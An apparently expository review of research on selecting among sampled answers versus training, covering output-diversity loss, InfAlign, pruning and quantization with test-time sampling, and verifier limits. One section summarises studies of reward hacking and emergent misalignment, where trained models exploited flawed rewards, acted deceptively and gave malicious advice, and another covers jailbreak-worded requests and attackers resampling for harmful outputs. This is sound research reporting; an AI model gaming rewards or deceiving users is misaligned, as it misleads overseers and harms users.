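If 60% of raters prefer A, the generator originally gave both answers equal probability, and τ is 0.1, the odds of A become 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so the trained model gives A 98% of the time. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove a general version of this result in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* and point out that the effect also removes harmless variation, such as the choice between two synonyms.

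Selection has a similar effect to training on what users see. If the generator produces A and B equally often and the reward model scores A higher, best-of-4 returns A 94% of the time. But the generator still produces B half the time, so a developer can get B back by changing the selector.

In practice, preference training is often not the main cause of lost diversity. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 published checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured diversity by how far apart the answers' meanings lay in an embedding space. The table shows the change at each training stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

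| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think version was trained on reasoning generated by two stronger models, and nearly all of its loss of diversity occurred at that stage. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model, and training it on a broader set of examples restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. The loss therefore depends heavily on the training data, and further training can reverse some of it.

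Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in one set of published checkpoints, where supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor for story writing from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO then lowered it to 2.17. But for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2, DPO lowered the branching factor more than supervised fine-tuning did, by 25.6% compared with 14.9%.

Best-of-N systems usually also sample from a fine-tuned model. A developer who chooses selection over RLHF therefore avoids the losses from DPO or PPO, but often already has the larger loss from the earlier fine-tuning.

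RL-Zero skips supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and its 93% shows that reinforcement learning need not reduce diversity much. On creative writing, however, it kept nearly all of the base model's diversity largely because training had changed little there. RL-Zero had no reward for creative writing, and its stories beat the base model's only about half the time, while the Think and Instruct versions won more than 97% of such comparisons.

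### Variety among the good answers

Some of a base model's variety consists of mistakes, and losing those does not hurt selection, so Karouzos and colleagues also measured diversity among correct answers only. By this measure, 83% of the loss in diversity remained on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact formatting instructions, and 38% remained on MBPP, a set of short programming problems.

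Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that only variety among acceptable answers is useful. They wrote 108 open-ended programming prompts that specify the input but let the model choose what the program does with it. A program counts as valid if it runs on every test input without an error, and two programs count as different if their outputs differ on at least one of those inputs.

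By this measure, preference-tuned models produced more distinct valid programs than base or supervised models did. Their valid programs were less varied, but there were many more of them. In an invented example, a base model might write 100 programs, of which 20 run, and 18 of those do different things. A tuned model might also write 100, of which 80 run, and 40 of those do different things. A selector that rejects broken programs then has 40 different programs to choose from with the tuned model and 18 with the base model.

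Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, define diversity separately for each kind of task and call it functional diversity. Two answers to a mathematics problem differ if they use different strategies, and two stories differ if their plot, setting or tone does. Answers to a factual question with one right answer should not differ at all. Eleven people judged whether 105 pairs of answers were meaningfully different. Language models that applied the task-specific definitions agreed closely with the majority (correlations of 0.90 to 0.94), while a standard embedding measure had a correlation of 0.78.

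Jain and colleagues report that functional diversity "does not necessarily collapse" during alignment, even when token entropy falls. They describe this evidence as preliminary. Their training runs also started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been aligned, so they cannot show how much diversity the original alignment removed. The result is a reason to doubt that lower entropy always means fewer ideas, but it doesn't refute the evidence that aligned models lose diversity relative to their base models.

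Their work on prompting is more directly relevant to selection. When the prompt specified the kind of difference wanted, such as a different solution strategy, aligned models gave two or three distinct strategies in five attempts at a mathematics problem. A general request for diverse answers did not have this effect. On questions with one right answer, the general request produced about two different answers on average, while GPT-4o and two other commercial models gave only one with the task-specific prompt.

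The prompting results suggest that a trained model may still be capable of varied answers that it rarely gives when someone repeats the same prompt. They also suggest that Karouzos and colleagues were too broad in concluding that inference methods alone cannot address the loss of diversity. Karouzos and colleagues based that conclusion partly on a test in which suppressing the Think model's written reasoning lowered accuracy and restored almost no variety.

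### Mixing a base model with its aligned version

A developer who has both the base and aligned versions of a model can also get variety directly from the base version. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) first drew ten answers per open-ended prompt from each version of Llama-3-8B and grouped those with the same meaning. The base model's answers were more varied, averaging 8.13 groups to the aligned model's 2.58, but they scored lower on a reward model, averaging 1.28 to the aligned model's 7.62.

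Their method, BACo, chooses between the two models as it writes. The best version follows these rules:

1. If the aligned model's most likely next token is punctuation or formatting, the aligned model supplies the token.
2. Otherwise, if the base model's most likely token has a probability below a threshold γ, the base model supplies it.
3. In all other cases, the aligned model supplies it.

A low probability in step 2 means several continuations are plausible, so this is a good place to add variety. With a higher γ, the base model writes more of the answer. The program switches models only between words.

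Wang and colleagues tested BACo on instruction following, dialogue and creative writing, with 11 measures of diversity and 2 of quality. They report a 21.3% joint improvement in diversity and quality over the strongest other inference-time methods. Pairing two aligned models gave almost none of this benefit, which suggests that the variety comes from the base model.

Four annotators also compared BACo with the aligned model and found BACo's answers more varied for 79% of prompts on one benchmark and 64% on another. They rated its quality higher too, at 4.04 against 2.83 out of 5 on the first benchmark and 3.83 against 3.44 on the second. The quality result is surprising because the reward model had scored the two methods about equally, and a larger group of raters should check it. At high values of γ, one of the models sometimes ends BACo's answers too early, so a program has to detect short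 answers and restart them.

BACo could give a selector a wider pool of answers without much loss in average quality. Wang and colleagues measured the average quality of all the answers, so how well best-of-N would work on BACo's output is still unknown.

### Training a generator for the selection that follows

Ordinary RLHF improves the single answer a model gives. If a program will later pick the best of four answers, the other three never reach the user, so improving them is mostly wasted effort. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) train the model for its performance after selection. They aim to maximize the chance that the best of N answers from the trained model beats the best of N from the original, with the usual KL penalty. They prove that standard RLHF can reach this goal by using a transformed reward in place of the original.

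The transformation for best-of-N follows from the earlier formulas. Let u be an answer's rank among the original generator's answers, and let F(u) be the chance that a single answer from the trained model ranks no higher than u. The best of N trained answers ranks no higher than u with probability F(u)^N, and the original's best has density N·u^(N−1). The win rate after selection is therefore

1 − N ∫₀¹ F(u)^N · u^(N−1) du

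Making an answer of rank u slightly more likely raises F at every rank from u upwards. Differentiating the win rate gives the value of that change, which is the transformed reward:

Φ(u) = −N² ∫ᵤ¹ F(v)^(N−1) · v^(N−1) dv

Before training, F(v) = v, and for N = 4 the formula becomes (16/7)·(u⁷ − 1). Moving an answer from the 50th to the 60th percentile adds 0.05 to its reward, while moving it from the 90th to the 100th adds 1.19. For a model that gives one answer, both moves would add 0.1. Training for selection therefore pushes the model mainly toward producing an occasional excellent answer.

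F changes as the model learns, so the exact transformation depends on the policy it produces. Balashankar and colleagues found numerically that a simple exponential, e^(10u), works almost as well for best-of-4. Their procedure has three steps:

1. For each training prompt, the original generator writes 100 answers, and the reward model scores them.
2. During training, the program ranks each new answer against those 100 and converts its rank u to e^(10u).
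3. PPO trains the model on the converted reward with the usual KL penalty.

They trained PaLM 2-S models and compared them with models trained by ordinary PPO and by several methods designed to maximize win rate, including BOND. Their models' best-of-4 win rate was up to 3% higher than the best alternative's for helpfulness in dialogue, and up to 8% higher for summarization. A larger PaLM 2 model judged the outputs, and its judgments matched human preferences on about 77% of test pairs, so human raters still need to confirm the gains, especially the smaller one in dialogue.

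The method doesn't require knowing the exact N in advance. On the helpfulness task, models trained with e^(5u) and with e^(10u) both beat the alternatives at N = 2, 4 and 32. However, these transformations are not the best for a single answer, so a developer who trains a model for best-of-4 and then turns selection off to save computation would have done better to train it for single answers.

InfAlign also covers selection by an attacker. If a model gives a harmful answer to a request once in a thousand attempts, someone who asks a thousand times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. Balashankar and colleagues model this as worst-of-N, where only the lowest-scoring of N answers counts, and use a reward of −e^(−10u), which changes steeply only among the lowest-ranked answers. On a harmlessness task, this reward raised the worst-of-N win rate by up to 5% over the best alternative.

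### When a flawed reward changes behaviour elsewhere

Suppose a coding test has a loophole that lets a program pass without solving the problem. A selector that uses the test may return a cheating program, but the model that wrote the program doesn't change. Training on the test changes the model's weights in a way that makes cheating more likely, and the model also uses those weights for everything else.

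Training a model on a narrow task can also change its behavior on other tasks. The forum post *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code. The models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and claimed that humans should be enslaved. This effect, called emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen models. The models were trained on supervised examples, so this experiment alone doesn't show that training on a flawed reward would have the same effect.

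Anthropic tested that in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., November 2025). The researchers used real coding environments from the company's reinforcement learning, along with synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on artificial documents to give it particular knowledge. According to the post's review, the result was strong and consistent emergent misalignment.

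The post's own experiment used only reinforcement learning and had a milder outcome. The model learned to exploit flawed rewards and sometimes found new ways to do so in unfamiliar environments. It did not become misaligned more broadly, and its new habits appeared almost only where it could reach success or reward fairly easily.

The synthetic documents may explain part of the difference, but the two experiments also differed in other ways. Together they show that training on a flawed reward can spread misbehaviour to other tasks, but doesn't always.

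Best-of-N can't spread misbehaviour this way unless someone reuses the selected answers. Fine-tuning a model on them is training, with all of its risks. In a long conversation, a bad selected answer also stays in the model's context, so it can influence later answers until the conversation ends.

### Safety when the selector is missing

Selection also leaves an unsafe generator unsafe, because it doesn't change the weights. Suppose a generator gives harmful answers to 10% of dangerous requests, and a selector reduces this to 0.1%. If 5% of these requests bypass the selector, the overall rate is 0.6%, and about five-sixths of the harmful answers come from that 5%. This could happen because an internal tool calls the generator directly, or because the system skips selection when the reward model is overloaded. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the generator without a selector.

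Even a working selector can return a safe answer only if the pool contains one. If a cleverly worded request makes the generator comply 99% of the time, sixteen samples include a refusal only 15% of the time. In the other 85% of cases, the program has to return either nothing or something harmful.

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, measured harmful outputs under a different inference-time defence, which adjusts the numerical representation of the prompt:

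1. The model answers the prompt, and OpenAI's moderation service scores the answer for 13 kinds of harm.
2. If the highest score is below 0.1, the procedure stops.
3. Otherwise, the program adds small random changes to the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens, and sees how the score of the resulting answer changes.
4. It moves the vectors in the direction that lowers the score and repeats, up to ten times.

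Saglam and Kalogerias tested their defence on five models, using 2,000 harmful requests worded to get past safety training. A moderation service flagged 218 of Llama 3.1-8B's answers without the defence and none with it. For Gemma 3-1B, the smallest model, the number fell from 278 to 59. They suggest that Gemma's safety training may be too weak, or its token vectors too small, for the defence to find a safe answer nearby. They write that the defence amplifies existing safety alignment and "does not fully substitute for it".

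The moderation service that counted the harmful answers also supplied the proxy reward that guided the changes. A count of zero shows that the service flagged no answers, but it could have missed some harmful ones. An independent judge would have given stronger evidence.

SmoothLLM, one of the defences used for comparison, is closer to selection. It generates answers to several randomly altered copies of the prompt and uses a majority vote to decide which to return. It reduced Llama's flagged answers from 218 to 122.

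These results don't compare selection with safety training, because all five models had already been safety-trained. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to make that comparison fairly. A fair comparison would need a generator without safety training, one reward model for both best-of-N and reinforcement learning, and a separate judge of harm. It should also test the generator with the selector switched off, since an average over requests the selector protects would hide the main difference between the two methods.

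## Whether selection can make up for lost model capacity

Developers also change a model's weights so that it needs less compute or memory to run. Pruning removes parts of the network, and quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Each usually lowers accuracy, as does choosing a smaller model. Drawing several answers and selecting among them might recover some of the lost accuracy.

### Rarer answers and unreachable answers

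Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering each problem in a test correctly, and a pruned version averages 10%. The pruned model might have a 10% chance on every problem, so correct answers are rarer but still turn up in repeated samples. Or it might still have a 40% chance on a quarter of the problems and never answer the others correctly, so selection can't help on those. The table gives pass@k, the success rate when a perfect selector chooses among k samples.

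| Attempts per problem | Original model | Pruned, answers rarer | Pruned, answers unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 87% | 34% | 22% |
| 16 | nearly 100% | 81% | 25% |
| 64 | nearly 100% | 99.9% | 25% |

An ordinary accuracy test, with one answer per problem, can't tell the two pruned models apart. With 16 attempts the difference is obvious.

Whether an answer is unreachable depends on how many attempts the model gets. A model that fails a problem 2,048 times might still solve it once in 10,000 attempts. If the attempts are independent, 2,048 failures only show, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 0.15%. For a service that draws 16 answers per question, even a 0.15% rate is little better than zero, because the pool would contain a correct answer only about 2% of the time.

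### Removing half of a model

In *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, Song and Zheng (2026) measured both kinds of loss, mainly in three mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models contains many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, has 256 experts per layer and uses eight for each token.

They tried removing whole experts, removing channels inside the feed-forward networks (which makes every expert narrower), and removing whole layers, all without retraining afterwards. The models then wrote 2,048 answers to each of 302 mathematics problems from AIME 2026 and Minerva, and usually 512 to each of 339 programming problems from HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench.

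With half its experts removed, the Qwen model kept 92.8% of its single-answer accuracy and 100.6% of its pass@k at the largest k, averaged over the four benchmarks. GLM-4.7-Flash kept only 75.8% of its accuracy but 100.4% of its pass@k. The figures can exceed 100% because a pruned model sometimes solves problems that the original missed. On Minerva, the pruned Qwen model failed 8 of the 226 problems the original had solved, but solved 13 that the original had missed.

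Removing half of the channels or half of the layers did far more damage:

| Half removed | Qwen parameters left | Qwen parameters used per token | Pass@k kept, Qwen | Pass@k kept, GLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original) | 34.7 billion | 2.95 billion | 100% | 100% |
| Experts | 18.5 billion | 2.94 billion | 100.6% | 100.4% |
| Channels | 18.5 billion | 2.38 billion | 48.4% | 18.8% |
| Layers | 17.8 billion | 1.73 billion | 9.4% | 5.4% |

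The three pruned Qwen models are about the same size, but expert pruning leaves the computation for each token almost unchanged, since the router still picks eight experts. This probably explains part of its advantage. Expert pruning saves memory, but each extra sample a developer draws to compensate takes nearly as much computation as one from the unpruned model.

The choice of experts matters as well. Song and Zheng compared three rules that use sample text to decide which half of the experts to keep. With each rule, the Qwen model could solve the same 29 of 30 AIME problems within 2,048 attempts. When experts were chosen by list position alone, it could solve only 13.

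Not every model tolerates expert pruning this well. After losing half its experts, Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it kept 91.6% of its pass@64 on HumanEval+ but only 7.3% on AIME. With 80% of its experts removed, it solved none of the AIME problems in 2,048 attempts at each.

### Which kind of loss occurred

Song and Zheng tested whether pruning had made correct answers uniformly rarer across problems. They randomly discarded correct answers from the original model until its average accuracy matched the pruned model's, then counted the problems that still had at least one correct answer. If the pruned model solved far fewer problems than that, pruning must have removed a larger share of correct answers on some problems than on others.

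With 75% of its experts removed, the Qwen model solved 96.7% of AIME problems, close to the 95.2% that this calculation predicted would remain solvable. With 40% of its channels removed instead, it solved 63.3%, compared with a prediction of 92.1%. That gap of about 29 points is unlikely to be chance, although its margin of error is wide (13 to 45 points) because there were only 30 problems. Expert pruning had mostly made correct answers rarer, while channel pruning had left the model unable to produce many of them.

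Individual problems show the same contrast. The original model solved 22 AIME problems in at least half of its attempts. It still solved 21 of them that often after losing half its experts, but only one after losing 40% of its channels.

A model's accuracy on a problem before pruning doesn't fully predict its accuracy afterward. Song and Zheng took LiveCodeBench problems that the original Qwen model had solved in every attempt and grouped them by the length of its answers. With 30% of its channels removed, the model's accuracy fell to 65.0% on the problems with shorter answers and 29.9% on those with longer ones. The pruned model still solved every problem in the longer group at least once in 512 attempts, so correct answers had become rarer but could still be found by sampling.

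### What rare answers cost

Finding a rare answer can take too many attempts even when the model is able to produce it. Song and Zheng counted the attempts each version of the model needed on the AIME problems to reach 90% of the original model's pass@2,048.

| Experts removed | Attempts per problem | Tokens per problem | Relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 98,000 | 1 |
| 50% | 22 | 110,000 | 1.12 |
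| 80% | 1,319 | 5.9 million | 59.6 |

The heavily pruned model wrote slightly shorter answers than the original, but this saved far less compute than the extra attempts used. The compute needed rises steeply somewhere between the last two rows. With 75% of the experts removed, the estimate was 246 attempts, with a range of 23 to 824, so a test on 30 problems is too imprecise for planning a compute budget.

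At 50% pruning, models pruned with the three rules for choosing experts needed 14, 22 and 58 attempts to reach the target, although they could all eventually solve the same problems. The model that needed 22 attempts had single-answer accuracy about 4 points higher than the one that needed 58.

### When the selector is not perfect

All of these figures assume a selector that always recognizes a correct answer. The only real selector in the experiment was a majority vote on the mathematics problems. For the Qwen model on AIME, the results were:

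| | One answer | Majority vote | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.6% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| 75% of experts removed | 38.5% | 66.7% | 96.7% |

The pruned model equals the original with a perfect selector but is 23 points behind when both use voting. Even with voting, it does no better than the original does with a single answer. Voting achieved about three-quarters of the possible gain for the original model and about half for the pruned one. This is expected when correct answers become rarer, because a correct answer that appears in 5% of attempts counts fully towards pass@k but usually loses a vote.

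Pass@k can also count lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 2,048 random guesses would include the right one 87% of the time. Real models don't guess uniformly, but Song and Zheng found that a Qwen model with a quarter of its experts removed answered one counting problem correctly, once in 2,048 attempts, through faulty reasoning. Its derivation contained two errors that cancelled out, one 243 too high and the other 243 too low. That answer added 3.3 points to the model's AIME score.

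Results on Minerva give another reason for caution about treating a higher pass@2,048 as evidence that a model is better at mathematics. Qwen3.5-2B, an unpruned model with 2 billion parameters, had a pass@2,048 of 90.1%, compared with 83.8% for the 4-billion-parameter version, but its single-answer accuracy was 13 points lower.

Lucky guesses matter less on programming problems. On LiveCodeBench, removing half of the experts lowered the Qwen model's accuracy from 54.8% to 49.1%, but its pass@512 stayed at 84.6%, so the main finding about 50% pruning doesn't depend on guessing. Removing 80% of the experts lowered pass@512 to 60.6%, a much larger loss than on AIME, where the same level of pruning reduced the number of problems solved from 29 to 27.

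### Answers just below the top

Pruning can also remove individual weights throughout the network. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B with a method called WANDA and tested the model on factual questions in several languages. They compared greedy decoding with ten random samples.

One question asked when the Azores were discovered. The original model answered "Around 1427", and the pruned model answered "the 15th century", which the test counted as wrong. Pruning had moved the first token of the original answer from most likely to third most likely, so greedy decoding could no longer choose it, but random sampling could.

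Across all languages, pruning lowered greedy accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the chance that ten samples included a correct answer barely changed, from 57.0% to 56.3%. Ten samples included a correct answer for 30.2% of 560 questions that the pruned model got wrong with greedy decoding. The same rate for the unpruned model's failures was about 20% over several repetitions, so the failures caused by pruning were unusually easy to recover.

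The recovery rate varied widely between languages. Ten samples recovered 59% of the failures in Swahili but only 12% in Bengali and Telugu, where the model may have been unable to produce more of the lost answers at all.

The 30.2% again assumes a perfect selector. To regain the 9 points lost to pruning, a real selector would have to pick the right answer for about half of the recoverable questions without replacing any of greedy decoding's correct answers with wrong ones. The pruned model might help with selection. When Wen and colleagues tested it on the correct answer and three other answers with similar spelling, it assigned the correct one the highest probability 82.1% of the time, compared with 85.0% before pruning. But a wrong answer to which the model assigns a high probability is probably harder to reject than one that only has similar spelling.

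Adding one worked example to the prompt also helps without changing the weights. It narrowed the gap between the pruned and unpruned models from 23.5 to 5.5 points in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. This takes far less computation than drawing ten samples and needs no selector.

### Retrying before retraining

The selector can be very simple if the failures are easy to recognize. In *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts*, Jha (2026) removed three-quarters of the experts from Ornith-1.5-122B, a reasoning model already quantized to about 2 bits per weight. On 120 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the number solved fell from 107 to 71. In 44 cases, the pruned model repeated the same passage until it ran out of tokens. The unpruned model, quantized in the same way, never did this.

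Jha first discouraged repetition with a sampling penalty, then added a retry rule:

1. A program checks the end of the answer as the model writes it.
2. If the text has started to repeat itself in a loop, the program stops the model.
3. It then draws a new answer from the beginning, and does the same if an answer reaches the token limit.
4. After three draws, it keeps the last answer, whatever it is.

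On saved answers, the loop detector flagged 72 of the 74 that had run to the limit and would have wrongly stopped 2 of the 360 that passed.

Jha then trained small corrections for the remaining experts and restored two more experts in each layer. The final test used 130 easy and medium problems held out from development, and Jha had fixed the rules in advance.

| | One draw | Up to three draws |
|---|---|---|
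| Pruned model | 89 | 104 |
| Pruned model with trained corrections | 100 | 116 |

Retrying alone solved 15 more problems, and the trained corrections alone solved 11 more. Together they solved 27 more, about the sum of the separate gains. In WebGPT, by contrast, combining reinforcement learning with best-of-N was little better than best-of-N alone. With retrying, the untrained model needed only 175 draws for the 130 problems, because most first draws finished normally.

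The rule checks only the form of an answer, so it accepts a wrong program as long as it is finished. After three draws, the untrained model still had 26 unsolved problems, 16 of which ended in a finished but wrong program. The corrections cut that number to 8, which suggests that retraining and retrying partly fixed different failures.

There is no result for the unpruned model on these 130 problems, so they can't show how much of the original ability came back. The 120 development problems allow a rough comparison. The unpruned model solved 107 of them. With the penalty and retries, the untrained model solved 88 and the corrected model solved 101. This comparison somewhat favours the pruned models, because they had twice the token limit and Jha had tuned the methods on these problems.

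The corrections also made the system 1.7 times slower and did not improve results on two older sets of shorter programming problems. The study covers one model and one training run, so the size of either gain could be quite different with another model or run.

### Quantized models and longer reasoning

Quantization usually does less harm than heavy pruning. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on mathematics, science and programming. Storing the weights of the distilled Qwen models in 4 bits instead of 16 lowered average accuracy by less than 2 points with the better of two methods. With 3 bits, the loss was about 3 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and more than 10 for one with 1.5 billion. Accuracy generally fell more on harder problems.

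They also tested whether extra computation at inference could help when spent on one longer answer instead of several answers. When the model was about to end its reasoning, a program added "Wait" so that it would continue. Longer reasoning generally improved accuracy up to a point, but quantized models gained more slowly than the 16-bit originals, so the gap between them tended to widen.

Liu, Sun and colleagues suggest that small errors from quantization build up over a long text. If they are right, a quantized model might do better with several short attempts than with one long one, because errors in one attempt don't carry over to the next. Their experiment can't confirm this, because they didn't select among independent answers.

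### Compressing a large model or choosing a small one

A developer with limited memory could compress a large model or use a small one uncompressed. Compressing the large model looks like the better choice when the method is quantization. A 32-billion-parameter model stored with 3 bits per weight takes about as much memory as a 7-billion-parameter model stored with 16, around 14.5 GB. Liu, Sun and colleagues found that the compressed model was about 17 points more accurate on LiveCodeBench.

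Pruning looks less attractive. Song and Zheng removed a quarter of the channels from Qwen3.5-9B, which made its feed-forward networks as wide as those of the unpruned Qwen3.5-4B. On AIME, the pruned model had an accuracy of 12.1% and a pass@2,048 of 60.0%, while the 4B model reached 45.2% and 90.0%. The 4B model was also ahead on the other three benchmarks, so the pruned model was the worse choice even with many samples and a perfect selector.

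Expert pruning again did better. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B with 75% of its experts removed could solve as many AIME problems as the unpruned Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, but fewer programming problems. Many developers would retrain a model after pruning it, which might change these comparisons.

### A 1-billion-parameter model against one with 405 billion

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) make the best-known claim for small models in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*. They gave small models many attempts at each mathematics problem and large models one. They selected with process reward models, which score every step of a solution. Some methods used these scores to choose among finished answers, and others to decide which partial solutions to continue.

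| Model | Attempts | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 72.2% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | many | 75.6% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | one | 71.4% | 23.3% |

The claim in the title is true only on MATH-500, where the 1-billion-parameter model solved 4 more of the 500 problems than the large model. On the harder AIME problems, it solved 3 of 30 and the large model solved 7. The evidence is stronger for the 3-billion-parameter model, which beat the large model on both sets, although its lead on AIME was only 2 problems.

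Most of the small model's gain came from the selector. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B scored 26.0% with one answer and 39.0% with a majority vote. With process reward models and the best search settings, it reached 66.2% before the increase to 512 attempts. The reward models in the study had between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, so even the smallest was larger than the generator, and several came from models specialized in mathematics. A 32-billion-parameter model also extracted the final answers, because the small model often didn't put them in the expected format. The result therefore compares a system of several models with one large model alone.

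Liu, Gao and colleagues report that small models can outperform larger ones with less computation at inference, but a full count has to include the reward model that selects the answer. The computation needed to process a token is roughly proportional to a model's number of parameters. If all answers are equally long, 512 answers from a 1-billion-parameter model take about 1.3 times as much computation as one answer from a 405-billion-parameter model. If a 7-billion-parameter reward model also reads all 512, the total is about 10 times as much, and with a 72-billion-parameter reward model it is about 90 times. The smaller system would still need much less memory, and memory is often the tighter limit.

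The large model did not use a selector, though it could have. In the same study, selection raised Qwen2.5-72B from 83.8% to 91.8% on MATH-500. Larger models gained less because they had less room to improve, but they still scored at or near the top.

The choice of reward model was also critical. With Llama-3.1-8B as the generator, searching with some reward models did worse than a simple vote. On AIME, more attempts raised pass@k a lot but improved the accuracy of the selected answers only moderately, because the selectors missed some of the correct answers the small models produced.

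### When a weak model faces weak tests

In an earlier paper, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argued that extra attempts might never make up for a weaker model. They sampled programs from a model until one passed the verifier, which was the basic unit tests from HumanEval or MBPP. They then checked the accepted programs with the much more thorough tests of HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

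Suppose 85% of the programs from a weak model that pass the basic tests are correct. More attempts make it more likely that some program passes, but they don't change this 85%. If a strong model writes a correct program 88% of the time on its first attempt, the weak model can't catch up, however many programs it writes. Stroebl and colleagues found that several models couldn't match GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy for this reason. The weaker a model was, the more often its accepted programs were wrong.

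This is compatible with Iyengar's finding that wrong programs from GPT-4o passed the basic tests much more often than wrong programs from Vicuna-7B (31% compared with 1.5%). Iyengar gives the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues give the share of passing programs that are wrong. If Vicuna writes a correct program 8% of the time and GPT-4o 88%, and every correct program passes, then at Iyengar's rates about 15% of Vicuna's passing programs are wrong, compared with 4% of GPT-4o's. The tests catch more of the weak model's mistakes in percentage terms, but it makes so many more mistakes that they form a larger share of the programs that pass.

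Stroebl and colleagues also considered what a wrong program costs. If a correct program is worth 1, a wrong one costs c, and returning nothing is worth 0, then accepting a program pays only if the chance that it is correct is above

c / (1 + c)

With c = 4, for example, the chance must be above 80%. Easy tasks tend to get a passing program within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. In simulations on HumanEval, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even with no penalty for computation. For some weak models and high values of c it was zero, so the developer would do better not to use the model at all.

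The numbers are for 2024 models and tests, and much of the effect came from a subset of tasks with particularly poor tests. The argument applies more generally, to any verifier that accepts some wrong answers. It doesn't apply when verification is exact, as with a program that checks formal proofs.

### An accuracy of 40% that falls to 10%

The earlier formula for the verifier ceiling gives the following results for the model at the start of this section, whose accuracy falls from 40% to 10%. T is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and F is the share of wrong answers that it accepts.

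| Verifier | T/F | Original | Pruned, answers rarer | Pruned, answers unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An LLM judge with the rates Iyengar measured on MATH-500 | 1.8 | 55% | 17% | 14% |
| T = 90%, F = 10% | 9 | 86% | 50% | 21% |
| T = 90%, F = 1% | 90 | 98% | 91% | 25% |

A better verifier can recover almost all of the lost performance if the model still produces correct answers, but less often. Even a perfect verifier can't exceed 25%, however, once the model can no longer reach those answers.

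The formula also gives a test of whether selection can restore the original single-answer accuracy. In this example, pruning cut the odds of a correct answer from 2 to 3 down to 1 to 9, a factor of six. Acceptance multiplies the odds by T/F, so if all the problems have become equally harder, the pruned model can reach 40% only if T/F is above six. The LLM judge's ratio is far below six, so no number of samples would be enough.

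The verifier in the middle row does qualify, and with it the pruned model needs nine attempts to match one attempt by the original. But the original could use the same verifier, and with four attempts it would reach 76%, which the pruned model can't reach however many attempts it makes.

These calculations assume that the verifier's error rates stay the same after pruning, but those rates may change. If a pruned model fails mainly by repeating itself, as Jha's did, its wrong answers are easy to reject and F falls. If it writes fluent solutions with one wrong step, F could rise.
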